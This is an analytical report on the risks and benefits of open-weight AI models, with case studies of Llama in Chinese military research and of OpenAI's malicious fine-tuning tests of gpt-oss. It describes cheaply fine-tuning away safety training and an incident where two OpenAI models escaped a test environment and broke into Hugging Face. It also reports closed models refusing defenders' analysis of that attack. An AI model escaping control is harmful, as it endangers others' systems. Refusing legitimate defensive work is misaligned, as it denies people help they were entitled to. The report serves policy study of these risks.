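# Openly released AI models: dual-use risk and the conflict between state and builder interests

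## Open-weight release, and why a state and a builder may judge it differently

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone may download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, billions of them in a large language model, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has them can run, study and change the model without asking the company that made it. Meta, OpenAI, the French firm Mistral and the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have all released open-weight models. Governments take an interest because many of these models' abilities are dual-use, meaning that the same ability can serve both legitimate work and serious harm. For example, a model that finds security flaws in software can help engineers fix them or intruders exploit them.

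A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on the servers of its builder (the company or laboratory that trains a model and decides how to release it) or of a partner, and users reach it only as a hosted service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, lists seven levels of access. They start with models that no outsider can use, followed by phone apps, services that programmers can call from their own software, services that let customers adapt the model, and then weights that users can download. At the most open level, the builder publishes weights, training data and code with no restrictions on use. Only that level matches what programmers normally mean by open source.

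Most models that people call open-source are not fully open-source. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that outsiders cannot rebuild a model from scratch without its data and training code. Builders who call a model "open" are therefore often less transparent than the word implies. Licences also differ, and Meta's licences for its Llama models restrict what users may do. For misuse, though, the weights are what matter, since they are enough to run and alter the model.

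The usual way to alter a finished model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. This costs very little because it adjusts the existing weights instead of learning them from nothing. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, put the price of training Meta's Llama 2 family at around $6 million in rented computing time. Stripping the safety training from a mid-sized chat model in that family cost less than $200, according to *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency. The low cost also lets a hospital adapt a model to its medical notes, or a small language community adapt one to its own language.

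A model refuses to help with a crime because its builder trained it to, so more training can remove the refusal. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide that the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, notes that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training, even when nobody intends it.

### What the builder gives up and what users gain

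A builder that runs its own model as a service can log what users ask, filter requests and answers, ban users who misuse the model, add hidden watermarks to generated images, fix a flaw for everyone at once, and switch the model off. Publishing the weights ends this control over every downloaded copy. The loss is permanent, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. A builder can still publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it, and products built on the old version keep its flaws.

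A builder can release a closed model's weights at any time, but no one can recall them afterwards. Websites that host models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can delete a page, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a significant barrier to casual misuse. A determined person will still find a copy on another site or a private disk. The builder therefore has to put any remaining protection into the weights before release, for example by keeping dangerous material out of the training data.

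Closed models aren't safe either. People get past their refusals with cleverly worded requests, and some builders sell fine-tuning as a service, which customers can use for the same purpose. But the builder of a closed model may notice this and can respond.

Users gain much of what the builder loses. They can keep confidential data on their own machines, pay only for computing, adapt the model to a specific task, and rely on it to stay the same because no provider can change or retire it. Some research requires the weights, especially interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it runs. A government can be such a user. AISI mentions that its Model Transparency team works with open weights. Open models also benefit people who never download them. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) notes that they reduce market concentration, and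 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that they spread power and leave fewer single points of failure.

Open-weight models can help defenders when closed models refuse to, as an incident in July 2026 showed. Two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff first asked closed Claude models to help analyse the attack, but the models refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish between analysing an exploit and launching one. The staff then got useful answers from a compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) cites the incident as an argument against restricting open models. The refusals did hinder the victim of a real attack, but this is only one incident, and a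 closed provider could fix the problem by giving vetted defenders a less restricted version.

Nobody has measured the total of these benefits well. Kapoor and colleagues called the economic gains largely undocumented in 2024, and a year later Özcan and colleagues could offer only estimates borrowed from open science and open-source software. This uncertainty affects the calculation below, which includes these benefits.

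Downloading a very large model is easier than running it. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that this Z.ai model needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, several times what an ordinary laptop has. Users who lack the hardware can rent it from a cloud company, so running the model is mostly a matter of money and skill. Tse and colleagues conclude that for the largest models the danger lies mainly with well-resourced attackers. One of the two organisations behind that conclusion sells such models, and their own framework describes a way around the need for skill, in which a professional team removes the safeguards once and posts the altered weights. People without the team's expertise can then download and use the altered model if they have access to the hardware.

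### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues center their paper on marginal risk, which they define as the extra harm from deliberate misuse that open models cause, compared with closed models, web search and other existing resources. A model that repeats information available in any library therefore adds little danger, however alarming its answers look.

To estimate the risk that open models add for one kind of misuse, an analyst first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The analyst then establishes what harm already happens without open models and what defences already exist against it. The remaining steps are to look for evidence that open models add to the risk, ask how easily defenders could adapt, and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate. The group applied these six steps to seven earlier studies, on subjects from phishing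 to bioweapons, and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six had not, on their own, shown an increase in risk, though their warnings could still be right.

The group also worked through two examples. It judged the marginal risk low in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders had them too and could also use AI, and the group knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with an open model. It judged the risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, the programs ran on a laptop or even a phone, and people had already been harmed.

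The verdict on software flaws dates from early 2024. In April 2026 AISI saw two closed models make some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began, and by its measurements the leading open models have recently trailed closed ones in hacking ability by only four to seven months. Several of the paper's 25 authors also worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. Neither point undermines the method, which requires the kind of evidence that would overturn an old verdict.

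A harder problem is choosing what to compare an open model with. It may offer much more than a search engine but little more than a closed model with weak filters. If the closed model has good filters and alert staff, the open one adds more. The baseline also changes, because once one builder has published a model of a given ability, the next can truthfully say that its own release changes almost nothing. Both the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can add up to a large one even if each looked acceptable by itself. A state that judges one release at a time may therefore approve a series of releases that it would have refused if it had judged them together.

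Knowing a model's marginal risk is not enough to decide whether to release it, either. Kapoor and colleagues state that their framework offers no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, and that it leaves out unforeseen dangers and the downsides of not releasing.

### Is openness good for the world?

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, asked whether more openness in AI would be good for the world in the long run. He used "openness" to mean chiefly the prompt publication of source code, algorithms and scientific ideas.

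In the near term, he finds nearly any form of openness desirable, because one person's use of an algorithm leaves just as much of it for everyone else, and giving it away spreads the benefit at almost no cost. The longer-term effect is less clear because openness also affects incentives. A rule that forces companies to share their ideas may leave them with less reason to pay for new ones. Voluntary openness is less of a problem, and companies have selfish reasons to choose it, such as attracting researchers who want to publish or selling support for software they give away.

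He worries most about the final stage of a race to build an AI far more capable than people. If every competitor has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and more of them end up close to the front. Suppose that making the system safe takes six months of work after the rest is finished. A developer who does that work will lose the lead to a less careful rival unless that lead is longer than six months. Having more rivals also makes it more likely that at least one of them will skip the work. A safety measure that makes the system slower creates the same problem.

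But Bostrom also sees two advantages in openness. It makes it less likely that a small group keeps the benefits of advanced AI for itself, and it lets outsiders check a project's safety. Outside checks are valuable because developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about performance, where the feedback is clearer. He calls his conclusions tentative, but he gives a lot of weight to the loss of the option to slow down, and he favours openness about safety methods, goals and plans over openness about code.

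The argument applies only partly to weights. A rival who downloads them gets the product of an expensive training run without paying for the computing, whereas code alone would not save that expense. But without the data and training code, the weights are less useful for developing the next model than full disclosure would be. How much an open-weight release makes the race closer therefore depends on how close the published model is to the most advanced ones and how much else the builder discloses.

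Bostrom expressly leaves aside how openness benefits the individual developer, such as through easier recruitment and prestige, because he is asking what is desirable globally. A builder deciding on a release usually considers its own gains first, since those are the ones it knows best.

### A small calculation

An example with invented numbers, in any unit of value, shows how a builder and a state can disagree. A builder expects a net gain of 20 from publishing a model, through users, reputation and sales of related services. Other people would gain 50. There is also a 1% chance that the release leads to a disaster that would not otherwise happen and that does 10,000 units of harm to other people, so the expected harm is 100. The builder considers only its own gain, so it publishes. A state that counts everyone's gains and losses gets 20 + 50 − 100 = −30 and objects.

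In a second case, the other numbers stay the same, but the builder expects to lose 10, perhaps because customers would run the free copy instead of paying for the hosted service, and the chance of the disaster is 0.2%. The expected harm falls to 20, so the total is −10 + 50 − 20 = +20. The state wants the release, but the builder will not make it.

| Invented example | The builder wants to publish | The builder prefers not to |
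|---|---|---|
| Builder's own gain or loss | +20 | −10 |
| Benefits to others | +50 | +50 |
| Expected harm to others | −100 (1% of 10,000) | −20 (0.2% of 10,000) |
| Total | −30 | +20 |
| What the state wants | No release | Release |

The answer depends heavily on the chance of disaster, which nobody knows. The total in the left column is zero when that chance is 0.7%, so it is positive if the risk is 0.5% and negative if it is 1%, and no test of a model can measure a probability that small. The calculation must also count only the risk that the release adds. If existing models already create a 0.9% chance of the same disaster and the release raises it to 1%, the expected harm from the release is 10 and the total becomes +60. The benefits must then be counted the same way, since people could get some of them from existing models.

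Making builders pay for damage can discourage harmful releases, but liability on its own can also prevent beneficial ones. At present, builders bear only part of the possible losses from the risks they create, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In the left column, a builder that had to pay a fifth of any loss would face an expected bill of 20, equal to its gain, and would have no reason to publish. A builder that had to pay the whole loss would refuse any release with a risk above 0.2%, although the total stays positive up to 0.7%, because it would bear all of the harm and receive none of the 50 that others gain.

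Because publication can't be undone, waiting can also have a value that the table leaves out. Suppose the 1% risk is an average of two equally likely possibilities: the model is harmless, or it carries a 2% risk. Publishing at once still has a total of −30. If a few weeks of testing could show which possibility is true, the state would approve the harmless model, worth +70, and stop the risky one, worth 0. The average would be +35, minus any loss from the delay. The builder would gain 20 from publishing in either case and loses something by waiting, so it has less reason than the state to pay for the test.

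Builders sometimes delay a release for security reasons. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026 but held back the weights until August 28, explaining that the model had become better at finding security holes than planned and needed more work first. Tse and colleagues cite this as an example of staged release, in which vetted security partners examined the model before wider access. Cornelißen adds that the company had missed its own announced date. The delay was short, but a builder that cared only about private gain would have had little reason to put off a release it wanted, unless it feared for its reputation.

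### Three kinds of conflict

In the left column of the table, the state wants a more limited or later release than the builder does. People usually have this conflict in mind when they discuss dangerous models, and it leads to demands for testing, licences or export controls.

The politics are different in the right column. A state that wants more release can pay for open models, exempt them from rules or press builders to publish, and it may do so for reasons other than the public's benefit. Brookings presents open-weight models as a matter of American leadership. It argues that people around the world will adopt the best models whatever country they come from, so if American policy hampers open models at home, others will take the lead. Özcan and colleagues found similar thinking in the White House in 2025.

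A third conflict arises when a builder forbids uses of its model that the state wants, such as some kinds of weapons or surveillance. This mostly happens with closed models, because a builder that runs the service can refuse those uses. Once the model is published, the builder can restrict its use only through the licence, and a ministry can ignore the licence and still run the model. Publishing therefore makes it harder for a builder to refuse its own government or any other.

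The example has so far assumed that the state counts everyone's gains and harms equally, but real states do not. If 40 of the 50 in outside benefits in the right column go to foreigners and the state ignores them, while the harm falls at home, the state's total becomes −10 + 10 − 20 = −20. It then opposes a release that would benefit the world overall. If instead nine-tenths of the harm in the left column falls abroad and the state ignores that share, its total becomes 20 + 50 − 10 = +60, and it welcomes a release that would leave the world worse off.

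States also want things from AI that their own citizens may not want. Bostrom lists military uses, the targeting of political dissidents and the suppression of protests and opposition movements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that systems that help a government interpret large streams of data could also be used for surveillance and social control. Another example is influence abroad, which a country gains when the rest of the world builds on its models. The table does not include this benefit.

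Bostrom saw another reason, besides accidents and crime, for a government to care about openness. A government may want to take over the leading AI project, and openness about what systems can do helps it see when and where to step in. But when builders publish their science and code, development spreads across many groups and countries, which leaves less for a government to seize. A state that hopes to keep the most capable AI in its own hands therefore has a reason to resist publication even where the expected harm to the public is small.

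## Llama in Chinese military research: a licence that could not be enforced

In June 2024, six researchers in China published a paper about ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions they had built from one of Meta's Llama models. Two of them worked at the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The other four worked at two Beijing universities. Meta's terms forbade military use of Llama. The news agency Reuters brought the paper to wide attention on November 1 in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024).

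The researchers wanted help with open-source intelligence, which is intelligence drawn from public material and has nothing to do with open-source software. Language models invented too many facts to be trusted with it. As Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, describe, they collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on them. That model has 13 billion weights and belongs to the first Llama generation, which Meta released in February 2023. (Reuters at first named the later Llama 2 by mistake.)

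Their evidence that this worked is thin. The abstract compares ChatBIT only with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that other developers also built from LLaMA-13B. ChatBIT scored between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on four standard metrics, all of which measure how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. An answer can share most of its words with the reference and still get the key fact wrong, so these scores do not show that ChatBIT invents less. A model tuned on military dialogues would also naturally come closer to military reference answers than a general chatbot would.

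Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT outperformed models roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, explains that the 90% figure was a claim about Vicuna. Outperforming Vicuna on military wording does not show how ChatBIT compares with GPT-4 in general. In one test that Cheung describes, ChatBIT correctly answered a question about the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not, but the researchers chose that example themselves. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's abilities or whether anyone had put it into service, and the researchers mentioned command decisions only as a use to explore later.

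### What Meta could see and stop

Meta's best chance to intervene was before the download, when a builder can ask for a name and an institution and can refuse applicants. But applicants can lie, and anyone who has the weights can pass them on. If Meta had refused the Academy of Military Science, a colleague at either university could have supplied a copy.

The researchers then gathered their dialogues from the internet, which involved no contact with Meta. Meta could not see the fine-tuning either. Cheung describes low-rank adaptation as a popular shortcut among Chinese military and police researchers. It adds a small set of new numbers to a model and trains only those, which a group can do on its own machines.

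Once the model was running privately, Meta could not see its prompts or outputs and had no account to close. Meta could learn about ChatBIT only because the researchers published a paper. A unit that kept its work secret would probably have gone undetected, so published cases are a poor guide to how much military use there was or how effective it was.

Stronger refusals would not have helped much either. A journalist or a student might also ask for a summary of public information about a foreign laboratory, and a model cannot detect when the person asking works for an army.

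### What a licence can do

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* sets the conditions for using the model's weights. It makes the company's acceptable use policy part of the contract and requires users to obey trade laws. At the time of the Reuters report, Meta's terms banned military, nuclear and espionage uses, and required any service with more than 700 million users to seek a separate licence.

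To enforce these terms, Meta must find out about a breach, prove who committed it, and find a court that can make the offender pay or stop. This is realistic with a large American or European company, which has offices and bank accounts that a court can reach and employees who may report a breach. Its lawyers will usually read the licence before its engineers build a product on the model, so the terms can work without anyone going to court. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* has an entry for government agencies and their partners who are unsure whether the terms allow their plans, but it only helps those who intend to comply.

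An American court cannot make a Chinese military institute open its computers, and a Chinese court is very unlikely to rule against the army on behalf of a foreign company. Even if Meta won, every copy of the model would keep working. If the user were anonymous, Meta would have nobody to sue. Meta provides an email address for reporting violations of its Llama 3 policy, but people can only report violations they notice.

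Cheung calls such restrictions "paper tigers", and RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, also describes enforcement as a challenge. Cheung's phrase is fair for armies and criminals but too sweeping for companies with something to lose. The same limits on enforcement apply to licences from Chinese builders, such as Moonshot AI's for its Kimi K3 model.

### Meta's reply

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use of Llama by the PLA was unauthorised and against company policy. This was true, but the policy could not stop the PLA from using the model. Meta also argued that a single, outdated American model mattered little in the competition with China.

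LLaMA-13B was outdated. It was 16 months old when the paper appeared, and in July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, which it described as a rival to the best closed models. But the researchers could have repeated their steps with the newer model, so LLaMA-13B's age is only slightly reassuring.

The word "single" was wrong. Cheung found that researchers at AVIC, a state aerospace and defence group, had used Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming enemy radar and reported scores 25 to 31 percent higher in a simulation. Researchers at the arms maker Norinco were exploring Llama 2 for simulated troops in military exercises. Like ChatBIT, these were research projects with no evidence of use in the field, but they show that ChatBIT was not an isolated experiment.

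Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, offered a more technical defence. She called 100,000 dialogues "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens, or pieces of words, used to train most language models. She had good reason to doubt that so little data added much ability, but she was comparing two different stages of training. Meta had already done the expensive part by training LLaMA-13B on a trillion tokens, and the researchers got that model for free, so they needed only a little data of their own.

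The best argument for Meta is that the PLA had alternatives. In October 2024, before the Reuters report, the military issued a notice requesting GLM models from Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai, to run on an office network. Llama's marginal risk was therefore probably that it saved the PLA some time and money in 2023 and 2024, and less after that as Chinese models improved. This judgement depends on what the PLA would have done without Llama, which nobody can test directly.

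### The exception for American defence

On November 4, three days after the Reuters report, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that Meta was making Llama available to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024), he named fourteen partner companies, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Oracle was using Llama to help technicians diagnose faults in aircraft, and Scale AI was fine-tuning it for tasks such as planning operations and identifying adversaries' weaknesses. NDTV reported that Meta made the same exception for agencies and contractors in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

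Meta had probably been preparing the announcement for some time, since recruiting fourteen partners takes longer than a weekend, but the timing made it look like a response to the ChatBIT story.

From Washington's point of view, the old ban was poorly targeted because it mostly restricted the United States and its allies. An American contractor with government work to protect has good reason to obey a licence, whereas the PLA could ignore it. The exception therefore removed a real obstacle for the American side and changed nothing for China. It also spared Meta the kind of dispute Anthropic later had with the Pentagon over a closed model, where a builder's refusal has more practical force.

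Clegg argued more broadly that the world will settle on some open standard for AI, as it did with the Linux operating system, and that America gains if the standard is American. He hoped this would preserve the country's technological lead while spreading access globally. These aims conflict, because every model that Meta publishes to win users in Brazil or India also reaches the PLA. The United States could still benefit overall if it has better chips to run the models on, or gains enough influence from their adoption, but Clegg offered no estimate of either. A Pentagon spokesman was more guarded, telling Reuters that open models had benefits and drawbacks and that the Pentagon would keep monitoring competitors' capabilities.

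### Chinese armed forces turn to Chinese models

Since 2025, most of the evidence has concerned DeepSeek and other Chinese open-weight models. That March, FDD (2025), a Washington research institute, cited a Chinese state newspaper's claim that DeepSeek was playing a growing role in the military's adoption of AI. State media have a reason to exaggerate this. Purchasing records are better evidence, although they show only what a unit asked for, not whether it received a working system.

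Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of PLA procurement documents calling for DeepSeek-based tools over a six-month period. The platform they appeared on posts around 25,000 notices a day, so they were a very small part of military buying. In October 2025, Reuters reported seeing a dozen such tenders, but only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen.

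McFaul and Bresnick give a fuller picture in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 analysis of thousands of AI-related PLA documents for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The records include requests for DeepSeek to translate documents, analyse flight paths, coordinate unmanned vehicles and support propaganda. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber operations training ground that would connect to DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack". McFaul and Bresnick caution that public documents do not allow comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted.

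Llama may still be part of Chinese military research. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested Nvidia chips to run a model listed as "DeepSeek-70B". It may have meant DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the best-known DeepSeek model of that size at the time, which DeepSeek made by further training a Llama model. If so, the laboratory was planning to use Meta's weights under another company's name.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report with the House's select committee on China. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises the report's evidence on military purchasing. In May the PLA sought comments on a plan to run DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models entirely on an internal network without internet access. A model available only as a service on someone else's servers can't be used this way. A notice of July 10 specified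 DeepSeek for a cyber training ground in wording very close to that of the Anhui request, so the two may belong to one project. The committees identified no real operation that had relied on DeepSeek.

Performance claims remain as hard to check as they were for ChatBIT. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours, but Reuters could not verify this. Cheung and Lau cite warnings from some Chinese military experts that one DeepSeek model sometimes produced unstable suggestions, such as assigning targets too aggressively, and that testers had used samples too small to support firm conclusions.

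American contractors value open weights for some of the same reasons. Lockheed Martin (2024) put Llama into a tool that processes large amounts of data securely on its own premises.

Keeping a model closed would not have shut the PLA out completely. In July 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained their own systems on the outputs of closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This technique, called distillation, copies only selected abilities of a model and does not require its weights. One PLA unit had GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries to run inside military networks. Distillation takes more work than downloading a model, though, and the closed model's builder has a chance of detecting it.

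### Meta's releases since then

Meta became less enthusiastic about publishing weights for a time, for reasons that seem to have had little to do with the PLA. In 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would need to be "careful" about what it released. Jiang's *Meta changes course on open-source AI* contrasted this with Zuckerberg's essay praising openness a year earlier. Meta then released some models openly and kept others closed, including Muse Spark.

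Meta returned to releasing open models in August 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reports that Zuckerberg presented American open models as the answer to Chinese ones and opposed restricting access to foreign models. She adds that Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, which gave the company a commercial reason to compete on openness. The first release was Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that can run on a laptop. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence. The licence itself does not ban military use.

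On October 15 Meta published Muse Spark Open, a much larger model with 816 billion weights. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises that it can run on Apple desktop computers, so an army could easily find the hardware. Meta did not give away its best model. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) notes that the company rated it below Muse Wonder, which it had introduced three days earlier.

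Chen's *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (2026) reports that Meta also gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and said the model met the thresholds of Meta's internal risk framework. But such training can't prevent a project like ChatBIT, which involves no requests that a model would normally refuse. Adapting the model has also become more convenient, because on the day Meta released the weights, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced software for fine-tuning it.

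## gpt-oss: a builder tests how its model could be misused before publishing it

Meta could do almost nothing about ChatBIT by the time it heard of the model, so a builder that worries about misuse has to look for ways its model could be misused before publishing it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models that it released under the Apache 2.0 licence on August 5, 2025. The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion weights and can run on a single data-centre chip.

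Builders of open models had usually reported how often a model refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that these figures describe only the model as released, which an attacker can change. So the group, all OpenAI staff, did what an attacker might do and trained gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, which they call malicious fine-tuning. They then compared the result with leading open and closed models of the day. OpenAI did not release the altered models and described its methods only in outline.

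### The imagined attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled team with good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They assumed this team could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of chip time, which would cost about $4 million at $2 an hour. Money alone therefore doesn't explain why the team couldn't build such a model. The team mainly lacks OpenAI's expertise and data.

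The group first trained the model further to stop it from refusing requests, rewarding it when it complied. The model then refused almost no dangerous requests and kept its general ability. Users have also removed the safeguards from gpt-oss since its release. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report that hundreds of such versions have appeared.

The group then trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises. They trained both with the software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. Most attackers probably could not obtain software this good. They left out a third danger that OpenAI tracks, AI that speeds up AI research, because they thought gpt-oss was too far from a worrying level for extra training to matter.

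### The scores

The closed model in the comparison was o3, one of OpenAI's strongest at the time. For biology, the group used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking a closed service. The open models were DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

OpenAI's main biology tests were all written. One requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. Another has multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that specialists rarely write down. In ProtocolQA, the model must explain how to fix a mistake in a laboratory procedure. TroubleshootingBench sets the same task with procedures that experts had used themselves and that do not appear online, so a model cannot look them up.

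| Biology test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on biological threats | About 20% | Higher | Lower | Too close to separate |
| Tacit knowledge | 63% or 80%, depending on the method | Between the two | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | Lower | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
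| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | Lower | Lower | Clearly higher |

The altered model therefore wrote about biological threats better than experts did but was worse at working out why an experiment had failed. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

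OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. The halving seems to have made little difference. Without refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut this way.

The extra training helped even less in hacking. The main test was a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text. On challenges for professionals, the altered model scored three percentage points below o3, according to OpenAI's model card, and Wallace and colleagues found that its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. For these scores, a challenge counted as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. The models were also tested on attacking five simulated computer networks,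 and none completed any of them unaided.

Wallace and colleagues say the gain was small partly because gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most failures also had little to do with hacking itself. For example, the model managed its time badly or gave up too early on an approach that was working.

An attacker can also try more often. The group estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional set. They thought making so many attempts might be practical for someone privately searching published code for flaws, but would probably deter an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

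### The rule for release

OpenAI judges severe risks under its own rulebook, the Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches the level called "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested whether an attacker could fine-tune it to the High level in biology and chemistry or in hacking. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that an attacker could not. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models can do in biology, because other open models already scored close to gpt-oss on most of the tests.

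The first answer relies heavily on a comparison with o3. OpenAI had already decided that o3 was below High, and the altered gpt-oss was generally no better than o3, so it was below High too. The margin in biology was probably not large. In July 2025, a few weeks before the release, OpenAI had begun treating its ChatGPT Agent product as High in biology.

The US government did not have to approve any of this. OpenAI paid for the test and, as Özcan and colleagues note, delayed the release in July for more safety testing. Its reputation and its earlier public commitment to the framework gave it reasons to do both. But no rule required the test, so another builder could skip it.

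### The rising baseline

OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found the altered gpt-oss generally better. While OpenAI was still testing, Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking and Moonshot AI released Kimi K2. OpenAI added both to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss no longer advanced the state of the art significantly. It was right to include them, since people could already download them. But within weeks the case for releasing gpt-oss had become stronger, although the model itself was no safer.

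The next builder can then count gpt-oss among the existing models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous ability and each new release adds 4 points. After ten releases the best score is 80, although each builder took only a small step. Wallace and colleagues warn about this gradual increase and advise builders to consider a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk.

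OpenAI's High level is supposed to provide that absolute limit. It would stop OpenAI at some point in the series, but it doesn't bind DeepSeek or Alibaba. If one of them published a model that OpenAI would rate High, OpenAI would prevent very little harm by keeping its own equally capable model closed. The marginal comparison would then be correct, but every builder can make it, and nobody is responsible for the total harm.

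Open models have improved a lot since gpt-oss. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, performs about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from that February. A builder that only matched today's open models would be releasing a model much more capable than gpt-oss.

The comparison was also uneven, because OpenAI fine-tuned only gpt-oss and tested the other open models largely as they were. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its competitors than it was, which strengthens OpenAI's claim that the release added little risk. It also means the competitors were more dangerous than their scores suggest.

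### A threshold that outsiders could not check

OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged the results, and it had commercial reasons to publish the model. But it asked for outside advice on the method from SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

METR (2025) reports that it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, although OpenAI had it remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study. OpenAI wanted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

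METR's main unresolved concern was where the threshold for High lay. In earlier tests, o3 had beaten the expert scores on three of four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA. The judgement that o3 was below High therefore seemed to depend a lot on one test, and the judgement about gpt-oss depended on o3. METR asked which expert scores a model would have to beat to count as High. OpenAI first replied that it decides holistically, and later said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not tell METR what they were.

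One recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying it measured something the other tests missed. Without ProtocolQA, o3 would have beaten the experts on every remaining test in the original set. The new TroubleshootingBench somewhat strengthens the verdict, since o3 falls short of the experts there too.

Özcan and colleagues criticise OpenAI for using a moving target and an internal framework, without external oversight. METR and the other outside reviewers did improve the study, and OpenAI added training data and a new test partly in response to them. But they were advisers and could not stop the release. Some judgement is unavoidable when no single score can establish that a model is dangerous, but OpenAI could still have published its thresholds so that others could see how close gpt-oss came.

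### Improvements after release

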